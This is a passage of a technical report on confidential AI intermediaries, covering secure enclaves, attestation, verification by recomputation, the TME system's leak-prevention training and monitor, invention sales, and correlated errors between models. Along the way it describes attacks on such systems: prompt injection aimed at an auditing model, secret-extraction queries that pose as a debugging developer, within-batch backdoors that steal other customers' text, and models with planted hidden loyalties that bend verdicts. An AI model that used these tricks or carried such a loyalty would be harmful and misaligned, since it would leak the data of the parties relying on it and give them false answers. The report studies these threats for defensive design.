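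Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could examine the private components during attestation. The user and the attestation provider would write down the user's concerns, the public model would read the secret code inside the enclave, and its findings would become part of the attestation. The researchers call the result a "soft guarantee".

Having a public model inspect the secret code could work for a narrow question about readable code, such as whether a program writes its inputs to a log. It would work badly for weights, because a language model can't tell what billions of numbers do by reading them. The parties would also have to trust the public model's judgement of the secret model, and the author of the secret code could manipulate that judgement with a prompt injection tested on the public model beforehand.

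A better use of the enclave is to make the audit unnecessary for privacy. Open, attested code can run the secret model in an inner compartment with no network connection or disk, and pass its answer through the output filter. Alice and Bob then need to inspect only the outer code. As long as the compartment stays isolated, the limits on what an answer and its timing can leak apply to the secret model too.

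Existing services differ in how much outsiders can check. Apple publishes the software images for its Private Cloud Compute servers, and its devices send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Meta announced a similar log, kept by a third party, for WhatsApp's Private Processing. Google had the security company NCC Group review its Private AI Compute, so users who can't inspect the system depend on that review. The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a design rather than an existing service, and it treats the data owner's right to audit the software as optional. They point out that without an audit, the data owner has to trust the model's owner as well as the host.

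### Logs, caches and deleted data

Nobody can prove that no copy of a file exists. Attestation can show at most that the software had no way to make a copy outsiders could read, so the parties have to look for every place where the software stores anything.

Operators keep logs to find faults, and an error log may include the text that caused the error. Many services also keep a prompt cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the opening of a text so that the model can process the same opening faster next time. Another customer who submits that opening may notice the quicker reply and conclude that somebody has used it before. Memory features save facts about a user for later conversations, which an intermediary must not do. The two parties can require software without any of these features and check the source code to confirm that they are absent.

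Encrypted copies are harder to rule out. The host carries the traffic between the groups and the enclave and can record all of it. If the enclave uses a new key for each run and erases it afterwards, the recording stays unreadable even if somebody later steals the machine's signing key. If the enclave reuses one key for years, stealing that key exposes every plan the host recorded in that time.

The host also controls when the machine runs. Intel, AMD and Nvidia don't promise to prevent an operator from stopping an enclave, and an operator could do so after seeing that a result is on its way. Restarts are also a risk, because the limit on the number of runs works only if the count survives them. Chuang and colleagues note that server enclaves lack the protection older ones had against replay, in which an attacker restores old memory contents. An attacker with the right equipment might be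 able to restore an old count this way.

### Other users in the same batch

Servers usually process several customers' texts together, in a batch, to make better use of the graphics processor. A normal language model keeps the calculations for each text separate. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov, Grobler and Shumailov (2025) altered the structure of models to break this separation. An attacker whose request was in the same batch as a victim's could then obtain the victim's text or control the reply the victim received.

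This kind of backdoor is in the sequence of operations and can leave the weights unchanged. A hash of the weights alone would not detect it, so step 5 should also cover the file or code that defines the model's structure.

Küchler and colleagues propose a check that uses proof rather than testing. A program follows each customer's data through every operation in the model and rejects the model unless it can prove that no customer's output depends on another's input. They applied the check to models published on Hugging Face and found more than 200 that accidentally leaked information between customers. The cause was dynamic quantisation, which saves memory by rounding numbers on a scale set by the values being processed. If the software sets one scale for a whole batch of customers' inputs, a large value in one customer's text changes the rounding for everyone else in the batch.

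The model must mix Alice's and Bob's plans to compare them, so the check protects the plans only against other customers. Alice and Bob can avoid that risk by paying for a machine that handles only their run.

### Running the calculation again

All the protections described so far depend on hardware. If the model's weights are public, another way to find out which model ran is to repeat some of the computation elsewhere and compare the results.

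The results rarely match exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. On graphics processors, the order depends on the chip, the software and the batch size. The differences are tiny, but when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and that changes the text that follows.

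A useful check therefore has to tolerate small differences and still detect a different model. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) has the host store a fingerprint of the largest intermediate values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker already has the finished text, so it can process all the tokens at once, which is much faster than generating them one at a time. It then compares its own values with the fingerprint. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

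The simplest method in *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) needs no fingerprint. The host and the checker use the same random seed, the starting value for the model's random choices, so an honest host has very little freedom over which tokens appear. The method almost perfectly distinguished a model from a version reduced to 4-bit precision, but it needed up to 300 tokens of output, and an intermediary that answers "yes" or "no" produces only one. A second method compares compressed intermediate values and needed only two tokens for the same test.

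For two parties, the main difficulty is finding someone who is allowed to repeat the calculation. The checker needs both research plans, so neither group can do it. Even the fingerprint should stay inside the enclave, because it comes from the private text and may reveal something about it. A second enclave with a processor from another maker could repeat the run, and a mismatch would expose a host that had tampered with only one of them. But each additional machine that holds the plans is another place they can leak from. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* makes the same point about enclave networks in general, where having more operators makes a wrong result easier to detect but a secret harder to keep.

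If the groups mix invented pairs of plans with their real pair to test the model, they can also use the invented pairs to test the host, by repeating those runs on their own computers and comparing the results. This works only if the host can't read the plans, since otherwise it could pick out the real pair and cheat on that one alone. Repeating the runs also can't show that the host kept no copy of the plans.

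### Proofs that need no second run

A zero-knowledge proof of inference would let anyone check the calculation without repeating it or seeing the data. Each group would publish a cryptographic commitment to its plan, which fixes the plan without revealing it. The proof would then show that the model with the agreed hash outputs "yes" when given the two committed plans. The calculation uses whole numbers throughout, so rounding is not a problem.

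Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a complete run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Proving all 163 chunks of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than eleven hours at the speed *Seal, Then Sample* reported for five of them, in addition to the slow run in whole-number arithmetic. Some parties might accept that delay for a single yes-or-no verdict on a patent or a research plan, but it is far too long for written explanations.

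The proof hides the plans from whoever checks it, but the computer that produces it has to hold both plans and the weights. The groups would therefore still need an enclave or MPC to keep their plans secret. If the proof were produced inside an enclave, an attacker using something like TEE.fail could read the plans, but could not make the groups accept an answer that the agreed model had not given.

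## One system built and measured from end to end

In September 2026, Duddu and He, of the Vector Institute and the University of Waterloo, published measurements of a working intermediary. Their trusted model environment (TME) runs a language model in an enclave and adds special training, a leak check and signed records. They describe it as the first design and implementation of the idea that Shumailov and colleagues proposed.

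Because TME returns free text, only tests can show how well it keeps secrets out of its answers.

### One question from start to finish

In Duddu and He's example, Alice holds a short text about Old English dialects and wants to keep three items in it secret: Tyne, Mercia and Early West Saxon. Bob asks from which language people translated literature into West Saxon. The correct answer is "Latin".

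1. Alice and Bob encrypt their text and question. The host forwards the encrypted data to an enclave that combines an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100, and the enclave decrypts it.
2. A model that Duddu and He have trained to withhold marked items reads both and writes an answer. It always generates the same number of tokens, 48 for a single question, and fills the space after a short answer with padding. This hides the answer's length from anyone timing the model.
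3. A second model, the monitor, checks whether the answer reveals a marked item, either directly or by describing it. If the monitor's verdict is unreadable, the system assumes a leak.
4. If the monitor finds nothing, the system releases the answer unchanged. Otherwise a third model, the paraphraser, rewrites it to remove the item and any hints while keeping "Latin". Duddu and He describe no second check of the rewritten text.
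5. The enclave signs a record of each step.

The monitor and the paraphraser are both Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and both reason before they answer.

### The signed records

Ordinary attestation covers only what a machine has loaded. TME also signs a hash of each private input, then a record that ties those hashes to the model, the prompt and the output. Two further records cover the monitor's verdict and any rewriting. Each record includes earlier ones, so a host that swapped the model or Alice's text would invalidate every later record. Bob can check that "Latin" came from the agreed model and from the text Alice committed to, provided she has published her hash.

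Hardware signatures are slow, so TME combines the hashes of several parties' results in pairs until one hash remains, and signs only that one. Each party receives the few hashes it needs to connect its own result to the signed hash.

The input hashes do not protect short inputs, a weakness that Duddu and He do not discuss. A 32-bit fortune has only 4.3 billion possible values, so if Bob sees the hash of Alice's fortune, he can hash every value on an ordinary computer until one matches. To prevent this, TME would have to add a long random number to each input before hashing it, but Duddu and He mention doing so only for the combined hashes.

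### Training a model to withhold marked items

The system uses latent adversarial training. Between its layers, a model represents the text as long lists of numbers, called its hidden state *h*. An attacker can write any number of prompts, but each can affect the answer only by changing these numbers. The training therefore changes the numbers directly and teaches the model to keep the secret despite the changes.

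Let *x* be the private text, *q* the question, *S* the marked items and θ the model's adjustable parameters. The training looks for the θ that minimizes

E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} −log(1 − P_θ(*S* | *x*, *q*; *h* + δ)) ] + β × E[ KL(P_θ ‖ P_θ₀) ].

P_θ(*S* | …) is the probability that the output reveals any marked item, and E averages over the training examples. The inner step searches for the change δ, of size at most ε, that makes a leak most likely. The penalty −log(1 − P) is about 0.01 when the probability of a leak is 1% and 2.3 when it is 90%. The outer step adjusts θ to reduce the penalty. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the original model θ₀. Penalizing this movement limits the damage to the model's other abilities. The weight on this term is β, which Duddu and He set to 0.5.

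They disturbed the hidden state at four depths, using eight search steps each time. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small add-on, about 2.1% of the parameters. Two more training terms reward safe answers and normal replies to harmless prompts.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues developed this targeted version to make models refuse harmful requests (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, 2024). On Llama-3-8B, it reduced the success rate of one attack, which writes the start of the model's reply, from 49% to 7%. They found the method hard to tune and tested it only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) warns that such training needs large datasets and can severely reduce a model's usefulness.

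### Leakage before and after

Duddu and He tested three models, Ministral-8B, gemma-2-9b and OLMo-2-7B, on three tasks. In the first, parties ask questions about one private document. In the second, each party holds a set of short encyclopedia entries and the model names the categories that all the sets share. In the third, parties search a private database by asking questions.

The tests used two kinds of hostile query. Adversarial queries either began with up to 32 examples of a model revealing secrets or used a trick, such as claiming to come from a developer debugging the system. Indirect queries asked the model to describe, spell out or encode a secret. The table gives the share of answers about the private document that revealed a marked item.

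| Query and model | Original model | After training | With monitor and paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, word for word: Ministral-8B | 100% | 18% | 1% |
| Adversarial, word for word: gemma-2-9b | 100% | 11% | 1% |
| Adversarial, word for word: OLMo-2-7B | 57% | 16% | 1% |
| Indirect, in any form: Ministral-8B | 64% | 21% | 2% |
| Indirect, in any form: gemma-2-9b | 49% | 34% | 5% |
| Indirect, in any form: OLMo-2-7B | 66% | 19% | 3% |

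The complete system leaked in at most 5% of answers on average in each of the three tasks. Training alone was much less reliable. In the database task, it raised gemma-2-9b's word-for-word leakage under indirect queries from 61% to 89%, and the monitor and paraphraser then brought it down to 5%. Training also made Ministral-8B reveal secrets in 9% of its answers to ordinary questions about the document, up from 1%.

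In a separate test, the monitor caught between 75% and 98% of real leaks, depending on the task and the model. It did worst on OLMo-2-7B's set comparisons, where it missed 13 leaks.

### The effect on answers

Duddu and He scored answers with F1, which combines how much of the system's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. A score of 1 is perfect. They counted categories for set comparison and words for the other two tasks.

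| Task | Ministral-8B | gemma-2-9b | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 0.637 → 0.624 | 0.813 → 0.804 | 0.731 → 0.714 |
| Set comparison | 0.684 → 0.671 | 0.778 → 0.638 | 0.684 → 0.689 |
| Database search | 0.639 → 0.623 | 0.660 → 0.627 | 0.687 → 0.671 |

Gemma-2-9b had the only large loss, in set comparison, the task closest to comparing two customer lists. It was clearly the best of the three models at this task before the training and the worst afterward. Parties who choose a model by its published scores could therefore choose the wrong one.

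On general multiple-choice questions, the versions trained for document questions lost between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points of accuracy. These are averages over five runs, which differed a lot. Ministral-8B's accuracy after training was 57.2% with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, while the original model's accuracy did not vary. The training probably caused this variation, so two parties should test the exact copy they intend to use.

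### The cost in time

The answering model takes 1.9 to 3.2 seconds per question, and the monitor takes another 8.6 seconds. If the answer has to be rewritten, that adds 29.4 seconds. An answer therefore takes about 11 seconds without a rewrite and about 40 with one. Hashing the model takes about a minute when the system starts. Hardware attestation adds less than 0.2% to the running time.

The difference between 11 and 40 seconds could itself leak information. Bob could ask the model to quote the place name if it begins with M and to say "none" otherwise. If the model does this and the monitor flags the name, Bob can infer from the delay that the name begins with M, no matter how well the paraphraser cleans up the answer. Duddu and He fixed the output length only for the answering model. Holding every answer until a set time would solve this, but each would then take at least 40 seconds.

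### Reading every record to hide one

Ordinary database search creates another leak. It fetches the few records most similar to the question, so a host that can see which records the enclave reads learns what the question is about. TME instead reads the entire database in a fixed order. The model writes a short note of anything relevant in each record, then answers from these notes at the end. The enclave signs the number of records read, so the owner can confirm that it skipped none.

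An observer who tried to pick a relevant record from those read was right 63% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 5% of the time with the full scan. Random guessing is right 5% of the time when one record in twenty is relevant, so the scans in this test probably covered far fewer than the 1,000 passages in the collection.

The length of each note can be a clue, as the order of reading can. Duddu and He acknowledge that the length may still be visible, and a record that contains the answer will probably produce a longer note. Padding every note to the same length would fix this, but they leave that for later work.

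The scan is also slow. Its overhead relative to ordinary retrieval rose from 233% with 10 records to 2,567% with 80. At 1.9 seconds per record, scanning 100,000 records would take more than two days. Several parties can share one scan, but Duddu and He consider larger databases impractical.

### Which secrets the test counted

Duddu and He call the remaining leakage negligible, but they describe their leakage rates as lower bounds because some secrets may have gone unmarked. None of their test collections came with secrets marked, so they used Microsoft Presidio, a program that finds personal details in text, to mark names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. If Presidio misses an item, the training does not protect it, the monitor does not check for it, and the score does not include it.

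Other researchers have measured how much Presidio misses. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) found that Presidio detected 89% of personal details in tidy text and 78% in messy text. In the tidy text, it detected 97% of names but only 73% of places. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested Presidio on 25 languages and a much wider range of details, and found that it detected only 7% of the most sensitive ones, which include health and religion. Duddu and He's texts were in English and well edited, so the 89% result for tidy text is a better guide to their test than the others.

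Presidio also marks many harmless items. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that Presidio caught every personal date, but that only 13% of the dates it marked were personal. Some of the "secrets" in Duddu and He's test were probably dates that nobody would want to hide.

For two research groups, the choice of categories matters more than the detector's accuracy. The secret in a research plan is usually an idea or a method, and Duddu and He's five categories include neither. They also omit the seller's reserve price. The parties can mark such items by hand, but nobody has measured how well TME protects them.

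The test was also easier than real use because Duddu and He removed every question whose correct answer overlapped with a marked item. The system therefore never had to choose between answering and keeping a secret, a choice it would face constantly when explaining why two plans compete.

### Who judged the leaks

For word-for-word leaks, Duddu and He searched the output for the marked text, which is reliable. For indirect leaks, they used a language model as the judge, Qwen3-8B, which was also the monitor. They had chosen it because it comes from a different developer than the three answering models. But if Qwen3-8B misses a leak as the monitor, it will probably miss the same leak as the judge.

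One reason for doubt is that, in the set-comparison results, the rate of leaks in any form equals the rate of word-for-word leaks to two decimal places for every model, stage and type of query. If both rates are correct, the models almost never revealed a secret indirectly, even when the queries asked them to describe or encode it. But the judge may have missed such leaks, or the table may contain an error.

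A judge that only reads the text also misses statistical traces of a secret. TME's training could strengthen these traces, because it teaches the model to avoid marked values, and Fairoze and colleagues linked such suppression to leakage. Nobody has tested this on TME, whose short answers leave less room for such traces than long lists of numbers do.

A small leakage rate also adds up when an attacker can keep trying. If each hostile query has an independent 1% chance of revealing a secret, Bob has an even chance of getting one after 69 queries. At 5%, he needs only 14. TME would need to cap the number of queries, but Duddu and He do not describe a cap.

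### Attacks outside the test

Duddu and He assume the hardware can be trusted and exclude side-channel attacks on it. Their machine has a fifth-generation Intel Xeon, a type of processor that Intel has confirmed is vulnerable to TEE.fail.

They also assume that the original model is honest. If that model had a hidden loyalty to Bob, the KL term would tend to preserve the loyalty, because it rewards the trained model for behaving like the original. Sheshadri and colleagues used latent adversarial training to remove five planted backdoors without knowing the triggers, but they knew roughly what the bad behavior looked like and could train on examples of harmful text. When a disloyal intermediary changes a "no" to a "yes", the bad output is an ordinary word, so there are no comparable examples to train on.

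Duddu and He tested an attacker who knew about the monitor and tried to get past it, and they report that these attacks were ineffective after training. But their automated attack tried at most three strategies per query for two of the models and five for the third, all from a fixed list of five. Their result is weak evidence, given how many defences Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke with tailored attacks.

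### What a frontier-size test would need

The three answering models are small because Duddu and He wanted them to share one graphics processor with the monitor and the paraphraser. They expect TME to scale easily, and cite work that applied the same kind of training to models with up to 70 billion parameters. The strongest current models are much larger, and most have secret weights, so only their developers can train them to withhold secrets. Both parties would then have to trust the developer's work. In an earlier enclave pilot with the UK AI Safety Institute, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own. Testing with a stand-in can show that the enclave works, but not how well the real model keeps secrets.

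People would need to mark the secrets, including methods, prices and other facts that the answer depends on. The texts should also be unpublished. Duddu and He's three collections all derive from Wikipedia, which is almost certainly in language models' training data, so a model could reveal a "secret" or answer a question using its training rather than the texts it was given.

The monitor would have to improve along with the model it checks, because an eight-billion-parameter monitor might miss a hint that a far more capable model has worked into its answer. A different model should judge the results, while people check a sample and a trained decoder looks for statistical traces. Strong models reason at length before answering, so a fixed limit of 48 tokens would be too short. Hiding the response time would require padding every run to the length of the longest.

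The report should state how much computing power the attackers used. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that larger Qwen2.5 models took 20 times as much computation to break with one attack and 2.8 times as much with another, but success rates were similar for all sizes. A low leakage rate against a weak attacker would therefore be weak evidence that the system could resist a competitor with a large budget. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one hostile query in 1,000 succeeds, the testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a leak, whereas Duddu and He's test sets had 100 entries each.

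Finally, the testers should plant a loyalty in some copies of the model before the training and check whether it remains afterwards. For example, they could teach a copy to favour one company in set comparisons, run it through the complete system and then apply the name-swapping test.

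## Penalties, checkable rules and second models

Hardware and training can make cheating harder but don't rule it out, so incentives also matter. A company that would lose its business over a stolen secret has a reason to guard that secret even if its enclaves are imperfect. A false answer is less tempting if one of the parties would notice it, or if a second model would have to give the same answer.

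### Selling an idea without giving it away

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to explain it, and a buyer who has heard the explanation no longer needs to pay. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow described this problem around 1960. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose a solution in *NDAI*, whose name combines AI and NDA (non-disclosure agreement). Some of the team work at Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrency, and Flashbots, which develops blockchain software. The proposal uses an automatic contract to release the payment, so both companies could gain if such arrangements became common.

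In their model, an invention is worth ω if the buyer invests in it and a smaller amount, α₀ω, if the inventor has to develop it alone. The buyer can take whatever the inventor reveals without paying. The inventor therefore reveals nothing, the buyer doesn't invest, and the inventor is left with α₀ω.

Stephenson and colleagues have each side send an agent into an enclave. The inventor's agent explains the whole invention, the buyer's agent works out what it is worth, and the two bargain over the price. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the inventor at the same time. If either refuses, the enclave deletes everything. Stephenson and colleagues assume that each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of the extra value. An invention worth $10 million with investment and $4 million without it would sell for $7 million, leaving both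 sides $3 million better off.

A zero-knowledge proof could show a buyer selected facts about an invention without revealing the rest, but the buyer has to know which facts to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel and expects a forklift, when the product is actually an elephant. An agent that reads the full description would not make this mistake.

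### The largest secret a penalty can protect

The physical attacks of 2025 showed that enclaves can fail, so Stephenson and colleagues ask how valuable a secret can be before the companies that run the enclaves would profit from stealing it. They split the secret so that *k* providers together can reconstruct it, but fewer than *k* learn nothing about it.

Let *p* be the chance that somebody detects a given provider's part in a theft, and *C* the penalty each provider pays after any detection, in fines and lost business. If detections are independent, the theft stays hidden with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and each provider gains ω/*k*. Otherwise each provider loses *C*. Stealing doesn't pay as long as

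(1 − *p*)^*k* × ω/*k* ≤ (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) × *C*.

Solving for ω gives the most valuable secret that the penalty protects:

ω ≤ *k* (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) *C* / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The paper's final formula is the same, but the inequality before it gives the chance of detection as *p*^*k* instead of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Under that inequality, three providers would protect less than one does.

The table shows the limit for a penalty of $10 million.

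| Chance of detecting each provider | One provider | Three providers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 million | $210 million |
| 10% | $1.1 million | $11.2 million |
| 1% | $0.10 million | $0.92 million |

If the chance of detecting a theft by any one provider is 50%, going from one provider to three raises the limit 21-fold. This is because all three would have to share the proceeds, and the chance that nobody notices falls from one in two to one in eight.

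This increase depends on the detections being independent. If all three cloud companies use Intel processors, one flaw in those chips could let a thief open all three enclaves with only one 50% chance of being detected, and the limit would fall back to $10 million. The bottom row may also be closer to reality than the top one, since some of the memory attacks leave no trace. And the penalty wouldn't deter a burglar or a government that has no enclave business to lose.

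Stephenson and colleagues estimate that enclaves could protect a secret worth about $1 billion. They assume five providers, any three of which can reconstruct the secret, and a detection chance *p* of only 0.5% for each. The result is high because they set the penalty at $7.5 billion, each provider's share of the enclave market's expected future profits. They also assume that conspiracies are easier to spot than separate thefts, so they raise (1 − *p*), the chance of escaping detection, to the power of 9 instead of 3. Without that second assumption, the same figures give about $340 million. They describe their assumptions as somewhat ad hoc.

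Splitting a secret among several providers protects it only while nobody is using it, and the buyer's agent has to read the whole invention to value it. If one enclave reassembles the text, its provider can steal it without the others' help. The alternative is for the providers to run the agent jointly under secure multi-party computation (MPC), which takes minutes per token even for a small model.

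### Budget caps for agents that make mistakes

Agents can also misjudge a price. Suppose inventions are equally likely to be worth anything up to $10 million, the agreed price is 60% of the value, and the buyer's agent misses that price by a random amount. The inventor's agent rejects every offer that is too low, so only the overpayments go through. Without a budget cap, the buyer loses money on average once the errors can exceed $4 million in either direction. Stephenson and colleagues show that a cap of $6 million, the agreed price of the most valuable invention, raises this threshold from $4 million to $6 million.

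The calculation assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely. A prompt injection in the inventor's file would push all the errors the same way. If it made the agent spend its full budget every time, the buyer would pay $6 million for inventions worth $5 million on average. The real average would probably be lower, because people with worthless inventions have the most to gain from a prompt injection.

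With the cap, the buyer still cannot lose more than $6 million on one deal, however badly the agent behaves. The buyer has to set the cap in ordinary code or in the account that holds the money, because the agent can be persuaded to ignore a limit in its prompt, just as it can be persuaded to overpay.

### Agents that cannot tell whether they are safe

The enclave only helps if the inventor's agent will reveal the invention. Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested ten language models in this role in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, a study funded by the British research agency ARIA. A buyer's agent asked each model for the full technical details of an invention. The prompt explained the NDAI proposal and told the model to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak.

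The test ran each model five times on each combination of ten inventions and four conditions, for 2,000 runs in total. In one condition the prompt said there was no enclave, and in another it simply claimed there was one. In the other two, the prompt made the same claim and told the model to call an attestation tool, which reported a pass in one and a failure in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed every secret detail).

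| Condition | All ten models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enclave | 0.303 | 0.587 | 0.184 | 0.629 |
| Enclave claimed | 0.445 | 0.894 | 0.237 | 0.750 |
| Enclave claimed, attestation passes | 0.468 | 0.926 | 0.640 | 0.219 |
| Enclave claimed, attestation fails | 0.091 | 0.437 | 0.091 | 0.009 |

On average, the models revealed only slightly more after a passing attestation than after a claim alone. Seven revealed more and three revealed less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each revealed about 71% less, and at least half of their replies revealed nothing. These two models may have had trouble with the tool call, since the claim-only condition didn't require one. A failed attestation made all ten models more cautious than the claim alone.

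If the seller's agent withholds details even inside a safe enclave, the buyer's agent knows too little about the invention to value it, and the deal fails just as it would have without the enclave. Bottazzi and Park had seen something similar when language models played Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances. Players whose talks had this protection formed fewer and weaker alliances than players without it.

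Revealing too much is the more harmful mistake. GPT-5.2 scored 0.587 when the prompt warned that messages might leak and 0.437 after a failed attestation. The invention's owner could therefore have lost a large part of it without getting anything in return.

The attestations were simulated. No enclave was running, and the tool returned prepared text. Bottazzi and Park consider this acceptable because a model can judge its surroundings only from the text it receives. But a dishonest host could supply the same text, so a model that trusts it has not verified its surroundings. The scores also cover only one reply, and a sensible negotiator might save some details for later.

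The inventor shouldn't leave this decision to the agent. Her own software can check the hardware's signature before she sends anything, and she can then tell the agent to reveal everything. If an intermediary model receives both files, no agent has to decide what to disclose.

### Auction rules that an auctioneer has no reason to break

A penalty works only if someone can detect the cheating. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) studied which rules an auctioneer would follow voluntarily when the bidders cannot see each other's bids.

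In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $60, the winner should pay $60, but the auctioneer can claim that somebody else bid $99 and charge that instead. The winner can't object, because a rival bid of $99 was possible. Akbarpour and Li call this an innocent explanation. They quote an auctioneer in Connecticut whose wife was upset because he had charged an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

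In a first-price auction, a winner who bids $100 pays $100. The auctioneer can't charge more without the winner noticing, and would earn less by selling to the other bidder. Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in a way that leaves every bidder with an innocent explanation for what they see.

An ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder remains, is credible for another reason. The auctioneer could pretend that a rival is still bidding at $80, but the one real bidder left might then drop out, leaving the item unsold. If the auction starts from the right minimum price, this risk outweighs the possible gain.

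| Auction | One sealed bid per bidder | Bidding one's true value is always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

Akbarpour and Li proved, in their trilemma, that no auction that maximises the seller's expected revenue can have all three properties. The basic version assumes that only winners pay and that bidders' valuations are independent.

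Later work modifies some of these results. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) finds that a seller with private information can profit by manipulating the timing and the minimum price, even in a first-price auction, and that only the ascending auction stays credible. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) avoids the trilemma with cryptography and a second round. If all bidders can see the sealed digital envelopes before anyone opens them, the auctioneer can't add a bid of $99 after reading one of $100. The auctioneer could still seal several false bids in advance and open only the most useful one, so there must be a penalty for leaving an envelope unopened.

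### Choosing a question whose answer the parties can check

An enclave that runs agreed code already stops an auctioneer from inventing bids, so the lesson matters more when a model decides the outcome or the hardware fails. In those cases, a party can check only its own file and the answer it receives.

Suppose the seller in the patent sale would accept $4.7 million and the buyer would pay up to $6 million. If the parties ask the model for a fair price and it is biased towards the buyer, it can answer $4.8 million. The seller will assume that the buyer's limit was only slightly higher, just as the winner of the second-price auction accepts the claim about a rival.

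Alternatively, the buyer could make an offer and the intermediary could reveal only whether it meets the seller's minimum. If the answer is "yes", the price is the buyer's offer, and the seller can check whether it is at least $4.7 million. The drawback, as in a first-price auction, is that the buyer will offer less than $6 million. If it offers $4.5 million, the two sides miss a deal that would have suited both.

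A false "no" is still hard to detect, because the buyer will assume that the seller wanted more. The parties could agree to open their sealed envelopes after a few years, when the figures no longer matter, and compare the figures with the recorded answer. A contract could penalize any mismatch, though somebody would have to show whether the host or the model caused it.

The two research groups could also ask the model for an answer they can check. Instead of a plain "yes", the model could name a topic from an agreed list of 20 that appears in both plans. If the topic is missing from one plan, that group will notice. Including "no", there are 21 possible answers, so one run can leak up to log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits instead of 1. This makes the verdict easier to check but gives up some privacy, and a shared topic doesn't prove that the plans compete.

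Akbarpour and Li's result also depends on knowing that the auctioneer wants revenue. A model may give a wrong answer for a reason no one could predict, or because of a hidden loyalty. The parties therefore need a task in which at least one of them could see that an answer was wrong, not just one in which cheating would be unprofitable.

### Requiring a second model to agree

For many questions no such check exists, but the parties can use a second model. If they relied on a single model and Bob had tampered with it, he could get whatever verdict he wanted. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob each choose a model, both models read the two plans, and the environment releases a verdict only if the models agree. Bob could still block a verdict by tampering with his model, but he couldn't produce a false one unless Alice's model made the same mistake.

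Honest mistakes are harder to eliminate this way. If two models each give a wrong yes-or-no answer 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.05² = 0.25% of cases. For a majority vote of three such models, the error rate is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

But language models' errors are far from independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 92% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. The errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the models always err on the same cases.

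If two models each have error rate *q* and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*). The next table applies the correlation of 0.56 to models that are wrong 5% of the time.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Two models agree on a wrong verdict | 0.25% | 2.9% |
| Two models disagree, so no verdict | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| A majority of three is wrong | 0.7% | At least 2.9% |

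The second model still removes some errors, but a wrong verdict gets past both models nearly twelve times as often as the simple calculation gives. Nobody has tested the correlation for research plans, where it may be higher or lower.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Hossain and colleagues' result fits a wider pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they had different developers and designs. Two parties who both choose the best available model are therefore likely to choose models that make similar errors.

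Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. A standard formula from survey research converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between errors. In Kohli's main test φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of the questions were ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so part of that 9.1% may be reasonable disagreement.

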